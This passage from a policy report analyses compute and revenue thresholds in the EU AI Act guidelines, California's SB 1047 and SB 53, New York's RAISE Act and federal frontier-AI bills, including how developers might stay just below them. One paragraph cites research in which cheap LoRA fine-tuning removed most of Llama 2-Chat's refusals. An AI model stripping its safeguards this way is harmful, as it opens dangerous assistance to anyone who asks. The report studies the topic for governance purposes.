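| When is a model general-purpose? | Presumed above 10²² FLOP | "Indicative criterion" of 10²³ FLOP |
| When does a company that modifies another's model become a provider? | Above about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3 × 10²⁴ for the systemic-risk duties | Above a third of the original model's compute |
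| When does a provider's own further training create a new model? | Above the same fixed amounts | Never |
| How accurate must estimates be? | Approximations within 5 per cent presumed valid | Within 30 per cent overall |

The changes to the numbers all favored the companies, but the change in legal form reduced certainty. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version no longer mentions presumptions for the lower category. The criterion is a rule of thumb in Schauer's terms. A model above 10²³ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below it is general-purpose if it turns out to have wide abilities.

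The Commission said it raised the threshold tenfold because several of its earlier examples were models that universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, which it decided did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover. It has not disclosed which comments persuaded it on the other points, and it also consulted civil society and outside experts, so the changes do not prove that lobbying succeeded. The new threshold excludes some models that the Act's preamble seems to include. Under the preamble, a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. One of the Commission's own examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, but its total of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP is below the threshold.

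The third change in the table apparently lets a company keep a later compliance deadline by improving an old base model instead of training a new one. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission now treats all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. Under the draft, a large enough improvement would have created a new model.

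### A modification below one third

The one-third test determines whether a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission made the test relative because the same additional training takes more compute on a larger model. It also reasoned that the original provider cannot foresee how such a large modification would change the risk, which implies that the Commission expects the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

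DeepSeek's models of 2024 and 2025 make a useful test. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses some 37 billion of its parameters at a time, so its training compute was roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek then trained V3 further to reason at length before answering, and released the result as R1. It reported using about 147,000 chip-hours for this further training, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million or so it reported for V3. On a set of 2024 mathematics competition problems, V3 solved 39 per cent and R1 solved 80 per cent, about as many as OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time.

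If a separate company had done this work on V3, it would have used about a sixth of the compute the one-third test requires. The Commission could still have called that company a provider, because the number is only indicative and the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a company that relied on the number would have concluded that it had no duties.

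Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent under $200 on a single chip to retrain Meta's model until it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests. Suppose the money bought 200 hours on an A100. With the Commission's own figures for that chip, 300 trillion operations a second at 50 per cent utilisation, the job took

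200 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

One third of Llama 2's training compute is about 2.8 × 10²³ floating-point operations, roughly 2,600 times the compute used for this modification. The modification made the model's existing knowledge available to anyone who asked, without adding any.

The switch to a relative test also opened a gap near the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Under the April draft, which added the two amounts together, the second company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew the first company's figure. The July guidelines omit that provision. The second company added 31 per cent, less than a third, so apparently neither company has to notify the Commission.

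### Why compute tracks capability, and how the link weakens

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as developers increase its parameters, training data and training compute. These scaling laws let developers forecast a large model's performance from the performance of smaller ones. Models that predict text better usually perform better on other tasks too, although nobody can forecast exactly which abilities will appear at which size.

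But the curve holds for a given training method, and methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, the compute needed would have halved four and a half times in the three years from December 2023, and a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP by using about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

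Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that training compute for the most advanced models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would become 64 times as large in three years, so a threshold that had kept pace with them would now be 6.4 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

The two trends produce opposite errors. If lawmakers were worried about what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could do in 2023, the threshold is now far too high. If they were worried about the most capable models at any given time, it is far too low and covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. The Act takes the second approach, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. By that standard, the threshold has mostly become over-inclusive.

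More recent evidence suggests that methods now matter even more. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how well its successive base models predicted unseen samples of the company's own code. The evaluation organisation METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as between 2022 and 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Unless OpenAI also increased its compute very steeply, better methods probably explain much of the acceleration.

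Three other techniques raise a model's capability without raising its official total by much. The first is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, which then generates a trillion tokens of private training text. The company trains a second model, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens that include this text. Training the smaller model takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the guidelines, the company must add the compute used to generate the private text, perhaps another 10²⁴, but not the 5 × 10²⁶ used to train the large model. The total is about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

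The Commission would have created a worse problem by counting the compute used to train the large model, because every small model distilled from a large one, even one that fits on a phone, would have exceeded the threshold. Some compute has to be left out, so the total understates what a distilled model has learned.

The second technique is additional training after the main run, as with R1. This compute counts if the provider does the training, but each operation can add much more capability than one in the main run. The third technique is reasoning at the time of use. A model can use a thousand times as many operations on a hard question as on an easy one, and none of these count as training. Two companies could offer the same model with the same official total, and one could make it considerably more capable by having it reason for longer.

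### The case for and against the proxy

The strongest defenders of training compute treat it as a filter and do not claim that it measures risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that it correlates with capability, that developers can calculate it before training begins, and that it is hard to reduce without giving something up. They would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then base any restrictions on the results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, takes much the same position.

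*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that if a regulator dropped the threshold and judged every model by its actual dangers, every model would need testing, which start-ups could not afford. The usual alternatives, such as the number of users, are available only after release. As in Kaplow's reasoning, the threshold spares most developers an inquiry that would clear them.

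In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She did not reject thresholds entirely, but recommended adjusting them as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

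In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the American policy writer Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds reward developers for cutting compute, which they already try to do. Many laws apply to firms above a certain size, and firms generally want to grow, so staying below the threshold conflicts with what they want. Compute, however, is a cost that developers try to cut whether or not a law refers to it. Ball concluded that governments will either keep raising the threshold, and regulate only the largest companies while small ones reach the same capabilities soon afterwards, or leave it alone and eventually regulate much of the industry.

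His argument is hard to answer for a compute threshold used alone. It also implies that a weakening link between compute and capability is poor evidence of gaming, since efficient methods would have spread without any law. Transformer accepts part of the problem and suggests counting the compute used in later training and even in running the model, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. The EU's designation power is close to the last of these.

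*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that reduce training compute while preserving or increasing capability: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing existing models to train new ones, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model is run. The Commission's guidelines, published some months later, address these techniques unevenly.

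- Expansion no longer helps, because a provider that starts from existing weights (a model's learned parameters) must add the compute that produced them. The same applies to merging several models into one.
- Fine-tuning counts when the original provider does it, but a different company can do a good deal of it without becoming a provider.
- Reuse remains open in the form of distillation.
- Compute at the time of use does not count at all.

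### How many models are above the line

In April 2025, the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which tracks the Act, reported an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above 10²⁵ (*Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. Both counts predate the large models of 2026 and are certainly too low now. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. They also considered a relative threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which captured a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

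More than a hundred models would be far more than the handful the Commission described. Each provider above the threshold could try to rebut the presumption. A provider whose model barely exceeds 10²⁵ while the leading models are at 10²⁷ ought to have a good case, since the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. But the provider needs lawyers and benchmark results, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. As the threshold becomes more outdated, rebuttals will more often have to settle which models are classified as posing systemic risk.

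Nobody appears to have shown that developers' training runs cluster just below the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This would be hard to study, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute and outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two or more. Official reports will not settle the question either because, as Ansari notes, regulators rely on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

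The permitted error also gives developers near the threshold some discretion. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days. If it estimates that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. At 35 per cent, the total is 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is below it. The guidelines require the provider's best judgment, so it may not pick whichever figure is convenient, but an official would have trouble proving that it had.

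If companies are bunching below the threshold, the bunching model from earlier in the report suggests they are probably smaller developers. A developer that would otherwise train with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stay under the threshold, make up the difference with better data or distillation, and lose little by doing so. A company competing to have the best model in the world gains too much from additional compute to stop at a threshold far below what the leaders use.

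A developer can also avoid the threshold by keeping its model off the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that clearly excludes the EU when it releases a model is not the model's provider there. If another firm builds the model into a product for Europeans, the duties fall on that firm. Meta's license for its Llama 4 models of April 2025 withheld the right to use their image abilities from companies based in the EU, but let Europeans use products containing the models. A license of that kind would probably not meet the guidelines, because the exclusion must cover such products too.

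### What companies asked for

The Act leaves many details of the systemic-risk duties to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. For signatories, the Commission has promised to focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their adherence in their favor when setting fines. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

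PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that its measures went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second objection is about the extent of developers' duties rather than legal certainty.

Meta's first objection, about legal uncertainty, has some merit. Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the concept of systemic risk instead of resolving it, and leaves private actors to decide much of what the concept means. Under the Code, providers write their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, without knowing in advance whether the AI Office will approve. A more precise threshold would not remove this uncertainty, because it concerns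 what a company must do once it is above the threshold. But by not signing, Meta also gave up the most predictable way to satisfy the regulator, which is an odd choice for a company whose main concern is predictability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, has asked the EU to raise the threshold for systemic risk, which it calls outdated. Raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would narrow the rule's scope without changing its clarity. Based on Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would remove about half of the models. The request is still reasonable, because the Act's preamble calls for the threshold to be adjusted. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶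 and review it periodically. The EU amended other parts of the Act through its Digital Omnibus, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral, made a third request, for a two-year pause, complaining that the rules were unclear and overlapping. A pause would have given them time without making any rule clearer. The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the Code a few weeks later.

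These requests came after the threshold became law, so they cannot have caused it. The consultation on the guidelines is a closer test of the thesis. The Commission announced in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that its aim was legal certainty, and companies had a month to comment on the draft. The final guidelines had higher numbers but a less definite rule.

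### The power to designate

Designation is the EU's main tool for dealing with a model like V3, which performed nearly as well as the leading models with a third of the threshold compute. Since August 2, 2025, the Commission has been able to designate models on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. There is no well-documented case of it designating a model below the threshold.

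The Commission can still designate a model just below the 10²⁵ threshold, but the developer will probably avoid this for two reasons. First, a provider above the threshold must prove that its model is harmless, whereas below it the Commission must make the case using the criteria in Annex XIII. Second, several of those criteria, such as the size of the training data, depend on facts that only the developer knows. As Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, the Commission could not compel developers to provide them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

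## Frontier AI bills in California, New York and Congress

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons attacks. Its definition of a *covered model* combined a computing threshold with a test of ability, whereas the EU has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and separately empowers the Commission to designate models. The introduced text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, as well as any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability).

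Wiener took the 10²⁶ threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made companies report to the federal government on models trained with more operations than that. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, reprints his reasons. He argued that the largest models so far had used only about 10²⁵ operations and showed warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Because nobody could rule out such capabilities in models ten times larger, he wanted developers to begin testing at 10²⁶, which made the threshold a proxy for capabilities not yet observed.

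The performance clause was meant to keep the threshold from becoming outdated. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and the clause would still have covered the new model.

### How the performance clause became a cost figure

Trade associations criticized the clause as soon as it appeared. In May, SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, signed a letter with the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and others complaining of "little to no certainty" about what similar performance meant in practice. In an open letter quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, objected to "undefined benchmarks".

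The objection to the bill's definition was reasonable. Before training, a developer had to decide whether its model would perform about as well as a hypothetical one, because no known model had been trained with 10²⁶ operations. If the developer found its model safe, it had to certify that finding under penalty of perjury. The Senate committee was sympathetic to the bill but agreed that the definition was unclear, and it asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to improve the definition.

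Wiener announced at a public meeting that a model would have to both exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million to train to be covered. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The amended text of June 5, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), added the cost figure and deleted the performance clause. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a report by a firm that tracks state legislation, describes both changes as responses to industry concerns. Wiener could instead have kept the performance clause and named the benchmarks. By the end of April, the bill already required a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to publish guidance on the technical thresholds by July 2026.

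This change fits the industry-pressure thesis better than any other described so far. Companies complained that a test of ability was uncertain, and lawmakers replaced it with a cost figure that tracked ability less closely. But the complaint was accurate, and the legislature's own staff shared it. Wiener defended the cost figure as a way to spare small companies. The trade associations had not asked for a number, and in their letter they also objected to the computing threshold, arguing that small models could be more dangerous than large ones.

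### What $100 million measured

The cost threshold in SB 1047 was a proxy for a developer's ability to pay for compliance. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that in July 2024 the threshold was about what 10²⁶ operations cost, so at first it hardly changed which models the bill covered. As computing got cheaper, 10²⁶ operations would soon have cost less than the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the compute threshold was "dead" and that the bill would now weaken over time instead of strengthening.

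He cited an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. If the price then fell by 30 per cent a year, the same quantity would cost about $34 million two years later. The largest run that stayed under the cost line would be

10²⁶ × 100 ÷ 34.3 ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

Under the original clause, the threshold would have fallen to 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations over the same two years. On these assumptions, the June amendment raised the 2026 threshold by a factor of about 23. The calculation also supports the companies' case, because a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $4.3 million in 2026. Many start-ups can afford that, so a clause that accurately tracked model ability would eventually have covered them.

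Mowshowitz pointed out that the earlier text addressed this by letting a developer claim an exemption if it showed that its model was no more capable than one already found safe, so most small developers would have had little to do except file a form. A small company would still have had to certify a judgment under penalty of perjury to claim the exemption. Mowshowitz also expected the leading models to cost far more than $100 million.

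The cost figure was uncertain because the developer had to estimate it from "average market prices of cloud compute". By Clark's figures, the same training run fell above or below the threshold depending on the chip.

The June 5 text also divided responsibility for modified models. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's model became responsible for the modified model if it used more than 25 per cent of the original compute. Later that month an Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU made the opposite change a year later, from a fixed amount to a third of the original compute. A company can check a fixed amount from its own records, but to apply a percentage it must know how much compute the first developer used.

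Neither form of the threshold tracks danger well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that its models begin to change their behavior after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens. On these figures, training GPT-4 took about 65 million times as many tokens as it takes to begin changing a model's behavior. The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against every modification below the threshold.

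The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division reset both compute thresholds starting in 2027. It left the $100 million figure to the legislature and acknowledged that lawmakers might have to lower it if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) still objected to the thresholds in an August letter to Wiener. It called them "arbitrary and shifting", compared them to the supercomputer limits of the 1990s, and argued that the cost figure would not protect start-ups, because many raise more than $100 million to train their models. It also argued that the agency would have too much discretion to change the thresholds. An investor can reasonably object both to a threshold that becomes outdated and to an agency's power to revise it, since either leaves a start-up unsure whether the law will cover it in three years.

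The firm misread the bill when it warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applied to compute spent fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, but the three models had used that much in their initial training.

Wiener's August 15 amendments also added a $10 million cost threshold for fine-tuning, which no agency could change. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by the bill's supporters, said that ordinary common-law principles would stop several people from coordinating to evade the law by splitting a large fine-tuning job into small ones, so the drafters were relying on a general legal standard to protect a bright-line threshold.

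### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The bill's main duty changed twice. Under the February text, developers could declare a model safe only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability. The June text instead required "reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. From August, the bill required developers to take "reasonable care".

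| Version of SB 1047 | Newly trained models covered | What a developer had to do about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Above 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | Reasonably exclude it |
| June 2024 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Provide reasonable assurance against it |
| August 2024 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Take reasonable care to prevent it |

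A developer that tested its model thoroughly but still could not tell whether it was safe would fail a duty to provide assurance, because that duty concerns the result. Reasonable care concerns the developer's effort. Drivers and doctors already owe this duty, and courts have applied it for well over a century. None of those cases concerns an AI catastrophe, but a lawyer can at least tell a client how judges reason about precautions.

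In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener that the state should not enforce detailed requirements before any harm occurred, and gave the "reasonable assurance" test as an example. SC Media reported that Wiener said he had made the August changes partly at Anthropic's request. A week later, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

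The companies that fell under SB 1047 did not all want the same kind of law. One company that influenced the text preferred a standard in Kaplow's sense, with courts judging developers afterwards, to a bright line. The trade associations would presumably not have called this certainty. Their May letter had complained that nobody could tell what a "reasonable margin for safety" was, and the Senate committee also thought the word "reasonable" appeared too often.

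### The veto and the California Report

The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the definition of a covered model. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system.

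Newsom's objection resembled the trade associations' argument that size does not measure risk. Yet the June amendment, which the associations welcomed, had removed the only part of the definition that reached smaller models. Keeping that part would not have fully answered Newsom, since a specialised biology model might do badly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous. But in trying to make the bill clearer and narrower, the legislature had made it easier to criticise for relying on size.

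Three months later DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained for about $5.6 million at rental prices. Its training compute and cost were both small fractions of the amounts that would have brought it under SB 1047.

Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise on what should replace the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) accepted thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and sorted the quantities they can be based on into four kinds, which become known at different times.

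| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer knows the answer | View in the California Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | Before training | Generally undesirable |
| The cost of making the model | Training compute | Before training | Do not use alone |
| The model's abilities | Score on finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Promising, but needs trusted tests |
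| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Promising, but often hard to observe |

A law cannot sensibly require safeguards during training if a developer learns only afterwards that the law applies to it. Bommasani and colleagues add that people must agree on how to measure the quantity a threshold uses, and that someone other than the developer should be able to check it. An outsider can repeat a safety test on a finished model, but can confirm training compute only by monitoring the machines.

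These criteria favor different quantities. Compute does well on timing and agreed measurement but does not measure how people use a model. Tests of dangerous abilities best match the purpose of a safety law, but regulators have not settled which tests to trust. The report would therefore use compute only as a first filter, if at all, much as Heim and Koessler had proposed.

The report was more doubtful about using company size as a threshold. DeepSeek was small but influential, and Anthropic and OpenAI had fewer employees than many ordinary corporations. A headcount threshold could miss such companies and catch a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. The report also recommended that lawmakers provide a way to change the metric as well as the threshold value.

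### SB 53

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. By then, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, state bills had shifted from liability to transparency. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not set a standard of care for the models.

The law defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ in later fine-tuning therefore exceeds the threshold. The threshold is again a proxy for general capability, but it now counts the further training that turns a base model into a much stronger one.

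A *frontier developer* must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model. Without this requirement, anyone who slightly modified a large open model would take on its developer's duties. The drawback is that two unrelated companies can together push a model over the threshold without either apparently becoming a frontier developer. The EU's rules have the same drawback.

The duty to publish a full safety framework applies only to *large* frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, and the legislature later raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay, as the cost threshold was in SB 1047.

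A revenue threshold better addresses the problem Andreessen Horowitz had raised, since a start-up can spend $100 million of its investors' money on training before it earns anything. But it also lets well-funded laboratories with little revenue escape the heavier duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would have to report incidents but not publish a framework. The California Report had warned against measuring companies by conventional size, but the legislature reduced the problem by using revenue only to decide which duties apply to developers already above the compute threshold.

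The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that earns $400 million in 2025 and $4 billion in 2026 counts as large only from January 2027, although its models may change several times in the meantime. Companies are less likely to stay under the threshold deliberately, because they would have to turn away customers worth far more than the cost of writing a safety framework. Counting affiliates' revenue also makes it harder to avoid the threshold by putting a laboratory in a subsidiary that earns nothing.

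SB 53 replaces the agency power that Andreessen Horowitz disliked with a duty to advise. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. These are the California Report's three practical criteria, so the law in effect makes legal certainty a goal of every revision. Only the legislature can act on the advice, so companies can rely on the current thresholds until lawmakers amend them, even if the thresholds become outdated.

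In September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, KQED reported. Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. OpenAI had asked Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, so that they would not have to follow several sets of rules.

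### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and its duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

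New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered distillation, which the EU's compute total mostly misses. If a developer used a frontier model to train a smaller model with similar abilities, the smaller model also counted as a frontier model, provided that its own compute cost more than $5 million. This test depended partly on a model's origin, which a developer knows before training and cannot change by training more efficiently.

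At Clark's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴. The distilled model in the previous section's example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, would cost about $4.4 million and fall just below the threshold. As computing became cheaper, larger distilled models would fall below it too. The clause also did little about a rival that distilled someone else's model, because the rival had no duties until its own spending on frontier models passed $100 million.

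The passed text forbade a large developer to release a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The text used thresholds to define which developers it covered, and a standard to determine which models they could release. Small developers therefore did not have to interpret the standard, but the few companies above the thresholds faced legal uncertainty where the stakes were highest.

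Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that large fines for technical violations of New York's RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, replied that he had designed it not to apply to them. The text supports Gounardes, since a company had to spend more than $100 million on frontier models before it could be fined.

After tech companies lobbied against the act, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Most of the language in the amendment, enacted in 2026, came from SB 53.

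| Question | Text passed in June 2025 | Text after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 10²⁶ operations |
| Which developers bear the most duties? | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models? | Covered above $5 million | Apparently no separate rule, as in California |
| May a developer release a dangerous model? | Not if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban, but it must publish how it manages the risk |

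Under the amended law, a developer can easily tell whether it has complied, because it knows whether it published its framework and reported incidents on time. It no longer has to predict what a court would consider an unreasonable risk. But a company can publish a weak framework, follow it, and release a model that the original text would have kept off the market.

This supports part of the thesis. Companies resisted the law, and legislators replaced a standard aimed at the danger with duties that are easier to check. But they kept the compute threshold and changed the duties above it, so the law became weaker without becoming easy to game. Hochul also had a separate reason for copying California, to give developers a common benchmark in two large states. Illinois has since passed a frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around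 transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Three proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which started from the states' thresholds. Its heavier duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to ArcaMax. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, notes that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas California and New York use revenue only to identify large frontier developers.

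A laboratory with billions in investment and no sales would have had some duties under the state laws but none under the federal draft. The draft's $50 million revenue floor exempts such a laboratory just as it exempts a poor start-up, even though the danger from a model does not depend on whether its developer has customers yet.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Obernolte's office calls it a national, risk-based framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer, and that Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road". The bill again uses size as a proxy for risk, at least in deciding how much each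 company must do.

The commentary Policy Gradients adds that the bill would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model. That power depends on how dangerous the particular model is, so the largest companies, though covered by a clear rule about size, would also face an open-ended judgment about safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom and supports the bill, is quoted in Capitol Releases warning against "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place". He preferred independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

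By December the FRONTIER Act had two serious competitors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version of it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Developers would therefore still have to check whether they met California's and New York's thresholds, whatever threshold Congress chose. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, giving developers one set of rules on those subjects.

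The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a mistake in its coverage would mostly mean that the wrong companies faced scrutiny. Coverage matters more under the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer just below a coverage threshold could release immediately, while a competitor just above it would have to wait for approval. Under the bunching model, this would lead more firms to stay just below the threshold.

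Approval before release gives regulators an option that SB 1047 did not. Because the model already exists at that point, they could test it to decide whether it is covered. The California Report's objection that test results come too late applies to duties during training and is much weaker here.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government act earlier, by placing evaluators inside AI companies and allowing officials to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published what appears to be the bill's outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A limit on capability growth has to apply during training, before the finished model can be tested, so a regulator would need to rely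 on compute, tests of partly trained models or the judgment of the on-site evaluators.

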